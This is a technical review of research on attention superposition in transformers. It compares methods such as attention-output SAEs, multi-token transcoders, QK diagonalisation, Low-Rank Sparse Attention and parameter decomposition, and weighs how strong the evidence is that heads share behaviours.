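Attention superposition is the hypothesis that several heads share one behaviour while each also takes part in others. To see how heads could share a behaviour, suppose one head gives three keys weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If both heads write the same information, the middle key contributes twice as much as either neighbour, although each head gives it the same weight as one of those neighbours. Researchers at Anthropic built a toy model in which two heads carry out five such behaviours.

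If this happens in real models, explaining one head's attention scores can mislead us, because the scores reflect only part of the behaviour we are interested in, mixed with parts of others. He and colleagues give this as a practical reason to look for better units, which they call attention units.

Researchers have tried several replacements for heads. They differ in how much they learn and how much they take over from the original model:

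| Method | What it learns | What it takes from the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | directions in the layer's output | attention patterns and OV matrices |
| Multi-token transcoder | what to read, which heads' patterns to combine, what to write | attention patterns |
| QK diagonalisation | matching pairs of query and key features | queries and keys |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | new QK matrices, and one direction to read and one to write per head | only the layer's inputs and outputs, as training data |
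| Parameter decomposition | how to split the weights into pieces | the weights themselves, and softmax |

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

An SAE can rewrite the combined output of a layer's heads as a few active features. Because the heads simply add, the input to a feature with encoder vector $w$ splits exactly into contributions from heads and key positions, apart from a constant:

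$$w^T \sum_h h(x)_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w^T W_{OV}^h\, x_j .$$

The sum shows which heads activated the feature and where they read from. Several studies have found that more than one head contributes to some features, and He and colleagues count this as evidence for attention superposition. The evidence is fairly weak, because two heads that do the same thing would also contribute to the same feature.

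In GPT-2 small, such features helped explain the position signal in the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had not fully identified. The important layer 5 features respond to a repeated name, and which of them are active depends on whether the name first occurred before or after "and". To test this without SAEs, researchers replaced the outputs of the two main induction layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. When the sentences had new names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", the model kept about 93% of its preference for the correct name, relative to zeroing the outputs. When only "and" was changed, to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The layer 5 features came mainly from head 5.5, whose attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases. The features therefore distinguish signals that an analysis of whole heads would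 combine.

In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also tried SAEs on attention outputs. They describe all the results in the update as preliminary. Adding the features to attribution graphs helped less than they expected, because the new features were often similar to ones already in the graph or easy to guess from them. These SAEs are convenient to train because they need only one position at a time, but they can't explain why a head attended where it did.

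### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues preferred the multi-token transcoder, which learns what to read at the key position as well as what to write at the query position. Feature $k$ has an activation $f_k(x_j)$ at each key position, a direction $d_k$ that it writes, and a fixed weight $\lambda_{kh}$ for each head's attention pattern. The predicted output at position $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = b + \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \lambda_{k0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h \lambda_{kh}\, A^h_{ij} \Big)\, f_k(x_j) ,$$

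where the term with $\lambda_{k0}$ lets a feature stay at its own position ($i = j$), so the transcoder can also imitate an MLP. The weights $\lambda_{kh}$ can be negative. A feature with weight 1 on its own position and −1 on a previous-token head writes $f_k(x_i) - f_k(x_{i-1})$, which responds to changes from one token to the next. Jermyn and colleagues often saw this combination but don't know its purpose.

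Transcoders with 100,000 features were trained on an 18-layer model, and many of the features were interpretable. One attends to surprising inputs, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others are clearly induction features that rely mainly on known induction heads, often with almost identical weights $\lambda_{kh}$.

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues restricted each transcoder feature to the attention pattern of a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features as unrestricted ones. Their features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

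The single-head transcoder is a special case of the full one, so we should expect it to do at least somewhat worse, and only the size of the gap is informative. Even a large gap could arise when every head does only induction. If a layer has three induction heads with slightly different patterns and all three copy the same information, a single-head transcoder may need three features where a full one needs one.

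Jermyn and colleagues compared transcoder features with ordinary SAE features that they passed through the model's heads. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner, which they consider weak evidence that a useful attention feature should specify both where to attend and what to move.

#### Features across layers

Heads in different layers might also share a behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads, and compared one SAE for both layers with two separate ones. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features. They consider this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers.

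However, the values in both layers are linear functions of the same residual stream. If a feature stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 and heads in both layers read it, a joint SAE needs to represent it only once, even if the heads use it for unrelated purposes. The comparison therefore shows that the two layers' values have information in common, but not that their heads work together.

### Learning new attention patterns

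Multi-token transcoders use the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Before turning to transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues had tried to learn the patterns too, by training a new layer with many simple heads to imitate the original one. They wanted to separate unrelated behaviours while keeping each complex behaviour in one head. To do this, they penalised every head by

$$\big( \|W_{QK}\|_* \, \|W_{OV}\|_* \big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1 ,$$

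where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

We can see where the limits on $\beta$ come from by assuming every nonzero singular value is 1. Suppose a head combines $k$ unrelated skip-trigrams, each with one singular piece in $W_{QK}$ and one in $W_{OV}$. The penalty is $k^{2\beta}$ for one combined head and $k$ for $k$ separate heads, so separate heads have the lower penalty if $\beta > \tfrac12$. Now suppose an induction head matches with $N$ pieces and copies with $M$. The penalty is $N^{\beta} M^{\beta}$ for one head and $M N^{\beta}$ if the copying is split among $M$ heads, because each head needs the full matching rule. A single head therefore has the lower penalty if $\beta < 1$.

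The new layers contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and for induction, but the results were messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the training was poorly tuned, and they set the approach aside.

#### QK diagonalisation

QK diagonalisation addresses only the attention pattern. One encoder turns a head's queries into features $g_k$, and another turns its keys into features $\ell_k$. Each query feature interacts with just one key feature:

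$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k g_k(q_i)\, \ell_k(k_j) .$$

Wynroe and Sharkey's method, by contrast, starts from every possible pair. Training compares the attention patterns after softmax and penalises feature activity.

This decomposition is useful only if it is very sparse, with far fewer than $d_{head}$ features active, because the singular value decomposition already writes any score exactly as a sum of $d_{head}$ products. Jermyn and colleagues had trouble making it this sparse without large errors in the attention patterns. In almost every version they tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention scores, however many features were available. In their experiments on single heads, the other features were mostly inactive. When they trained on a whole layer, half of the other features raised attention scores and half lowered them, so they cancelled out.

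The induction features were often interpretable, and many were more complex than matching one token with itself. Some worked on surnames, and others on syllables within words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single products can't describe how heads form their patterns, and they then tried features with several dimensions.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of new heads. He and colleagues train these heads to predict the original layer's output from its input. Each head reads one direction $v_h$ and writes one direction $w_h$, and at each position only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute:

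$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v_h^T x_j , \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h\, \in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_h .$$

The patterns $A^h$ come from newly learned QK matrices. To save parameters, groups of heads share one of them:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| New heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK matrices | 96 | 256 |
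| New heads active per position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

He et al. tested whether Lorsa needed new QK matrices. With the original matrices fixed, 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output remained unexplained, compared with 11.3% when the matrices were trained from random values. Training therefore improves on the original matrices, but only slightly.

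Lorsa recovered versions of several known heads in Pythia-160M, including induction heads and heads that attend mostly to the first token. Its versions are usually narrower. For example, one Lorsa head performs induction only when the token to copy is "you", and draws almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7, both of which contribute to induction. To compare interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each unit and then predict its activity from the description. In 24 comparisons with SAEs of the same size, Lorsa did better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the rest.

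In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found heads that work together on arithmetic. For "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the final position:

- One responds to numbers from 27 to 43.
- One responds to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6.
- One responds to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 meets all three conditions, although no head identifies it alone. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

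He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads each new head draws on, by finding the smallest number that accounts for more than 90% of its output. In Pythia-160M, about half of the new heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. About half are therefore spread over several original heads, although the paper's main text gives only about 25%. Even the correct figure describes Lorsa's own heads, which may not match the model's own units of computation, because Lorsa learns its heads from the layer's total output and can merge the work of two original heads whenever this reduces the error.

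Most of the new heads were inactive, which wastes much of the computation. He et al. also looked for Q- or K-composition between Lorsa heads but found none, so they have not yet reconstructed even the link between previous-token and induction heads in terms of Lorsa heads.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself, instead of replacing its heads, by giving GPT-2 additional training that encourages sparse attention. It then builds attribution graphs for the original and the sparse model. To account for 90% of the connections between features, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions. The sparse model is easier to analyse, but its simpler graphs don't explain how the original worked, because the original may have used all the extra connections.

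### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues at the company Goodfire call their version adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta ,$$

where every piece has rank one, $\Delta$ is a small remainder, and there may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Unlike the singular value decomposition, the method chooses pieces by their effect on the model's final output:

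1. A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, with a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by some number between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model with these altered weights. It can therefore remove an unimportant piece completely, partly or not at all.
3. Training penalises any change in the model's predictions. Some of the multipliers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
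4. Further penalties encourage the method to mark few pieces as important on each text, and to make each piece important on few texts.

The damaging choices in step 3 matter because pieces can hide each other's effects. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test might classify both as unimportant. An optimiser that searches for damaging removals will remove only one of them and change the logit by 5, so both have to count as important. Decompositions that memorise a separate piece for every text also fail this requirement, because pieces meant for other texts would interfere.

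#### Pieces that span heads

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer, then split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and on average 205 were important at each position. They studied attention mainly in the layer they call layer 1, where 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces stayed in use.

The method treats the query matrices of all heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for the keys. Each query piece therefore reads a single direction $v_c$ from the residual stream but adds a different vector $a_c^h$ to each head's query. Each key piece reads a direction $w_e$ and adds $b_e^h$ to each head's key. The attention score in head $h$ is then

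$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_c \sum_e (v_c^T x_i)\,(w_e^T x_j)\,\big[ (a_c^h)^T R^{\tau}\, b_e^h \big] ,$$

where $R^{\tau}$ is the rotation for the offset between the positions. (The remainders would add further terms.) The first two factors measure how active the pieces are, and they are the same in all six heads. Only the bracket depends on the head and the offset. With 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, there are 720 brackets for each head and offset.

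Query piece 316 and key piece 329 stood out as a pair. The first was important on 96.7% of tokens and the second on 99.8%. Because both are almost always active, their contribution depends mainly on distance, much like that of the query and key biases in a rotary model. The contribution was large for nearby positions and smaller or negative further back. This pattern was clearest in head 1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, but it also appeared in other heads.

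Bushnaq and colleagues then removed query pieces and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing piece 316 strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect on this average. On individual prompts, they also subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores, which eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

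These heads don't seem to be redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads read from the residual stream and found that they overlapped about as little as random subspaces would. A head in this model can move at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads may attend to the same token to move more information. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

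Query piece 316 also works with key piece 119, which is active on punctuation, newlines and some common words such as "and". Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that differ from head to head. Query piece 308 is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when an earlier "it" or "there" activates one of two matching key pieces, and it works mostly through heads 3 and 5. This helps the model recognise constructions such as "there is", although the attention sometimes goes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

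#### How far to trust the pieces

The decomposition keeps most of the model's behaviour, but not all of it. The original prediction loss was 2.71. With only the important pieces it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold, which is about as good as the model was after 8% to 12% of its training. An optimiser that searched long enough could also still do great damage by removing supposedly unimportant pieces. The difference between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40.2 after 320. (The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.)

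Most pieces have nonzero weights in every head, but this is weak evidence of shared computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The size of a query piece in a given head also depends on the arbitrary scaling between query and key weights, which doesn't affect the brackets.

The removal experiments are better evidence, but they show only that the heads depend on a common component, not that their separate outputs form a single computation. Several heads could have independently learned to attend to the preceding token, all relying on the same direction that is always present in the residual stream. A single query piece could then represent that direction for all the heads, and removing it would disrupt all of them.

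### Is there attention superposition in real models?

The papers reach different conclusions partly because they ask for different evidence:

| Source | Conclusion | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues (2025) | significant evidence of attention superposition | features that can use several heads work better than features that can use only one |
| Bushnaq and colleagues (April 2026) | heads share computations, which need not be superposition | for superposition, a layer must carry out more computations than the number of heads that share them |
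| Luger and colleagues (May 2026) | suspected, but no confirmed example in a real language model | a specific behaviour that becomes clear only when we look at several heads together |

The two Anthropic papers share several authors, and their conclusions are compatible. Comparing reconstruction errors can suggest that many features span several heads without identifying any such feature with certainty.

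Luger and colleagues say two findings would persuade them. One is a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when we view a few heads together. The other is a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active. They exclude a known group of heads that together manage line breaks, because each of those heads makes sense alone.

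By this standard, the previous-token result of Bushnaq and colleagues probably doesn't count either, since head 1 is recognisable as a previous-token head on its own. The result comes closer to the looser definition of attention superposition, because the heads that share this behaviour also attend to text boundaries. But Bushnaq and colleagues require more than sharing: there must be more separate computations than heads. Layer 1 has 15 query pieces and only six heads, but this doesn't establish the number of computations, because one piece can take part in several computations and one computation can need several pieces.

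Lorsa's estimates don't settle the question, because they count units that Lorsa learned. A convincing case would probably combine the approaches by identifying a behaviour, showing that it depends on small contributions from several heads, and showing that the same heads carry out more behaviours than there are heads.

### Behaviours that may need many dimensions

Some behaviours might be hard to understand even if we could separate them all from one another. A neuron is fairly easy to describe because it reads from one direction and writes to one, but a head's behaviour may depend on up to $d_{head}$ pairs of directions together.

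A bilinear form always splits into rank-one pieces, but this doesn't mean that we can replace a head with several rank-one heads. Suppose every token has three properties, each either +1 or −1, and a head has to attend to the key that agrees with the query on all three. It multiplies the query's and the key's values for each property, adds the products and multiplies the sum by 3. If the text contains one key for each of the eight combinations, the weights are as follows:

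| Properties that agree | Weight per key, one head of rank 3 | Weight per key, average of three heads of rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

In the last column, each head scores keys on a single property and divides its attention among the four that match. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because the key that matches on all three properties can never get more than a quarter of any head's attention. Separate heads can only add their weights. The single head works because softmax turns a sum of scores into a product of exponentials, so a key needs all three matches to get a large weight.

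This may be why the methods above have trouble simplifying the QK side. He and colleagues wanted heads with low-rank QK matrices, but performance dropped sharply when they made the dimension smaller than in the original heads, even though they kept the total number of parameters constant. They suggest that an induction head may inherently need many dimensions because it has to match many different preceding tokens. QK diagonalisation with single products had a similar limit.

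A head with a high-rank QK matrix doesn't necessarily have a high-rank behaviour. O'Desky found that a typical head uses dozens of singular directions, but a head with 20 unrelated rank-two behaviours could also use that many. Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviours need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have already interpreted some features. They also think some behaviours may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

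A related problem on the OV side is that attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all write one direction per feature, so they divide a general copying behaviour into many special cases. Lorsa has separate induction heads for "ve", for last names and for Italian text, which may be parts of one mechanism. Grouping features that use the same attention pattern might reunite such pieces. When Jermyn and colleagues did this, the groups had a smooth range of sizes, with no clear gap between narrow behaviours and broad ones. Bushnaq and colleagues' method for grouping pieces considers only those that are important at the same position, so it can miss the connection between the query and key pieces of an induction head, which may never be important at the same position.

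Luger and colleagues would like to see one high-rank behaviour explained in full, with a description that is accurate across all kinds of text. The answer-selection head might be a candidate, though they don't know whether superposition is involved.
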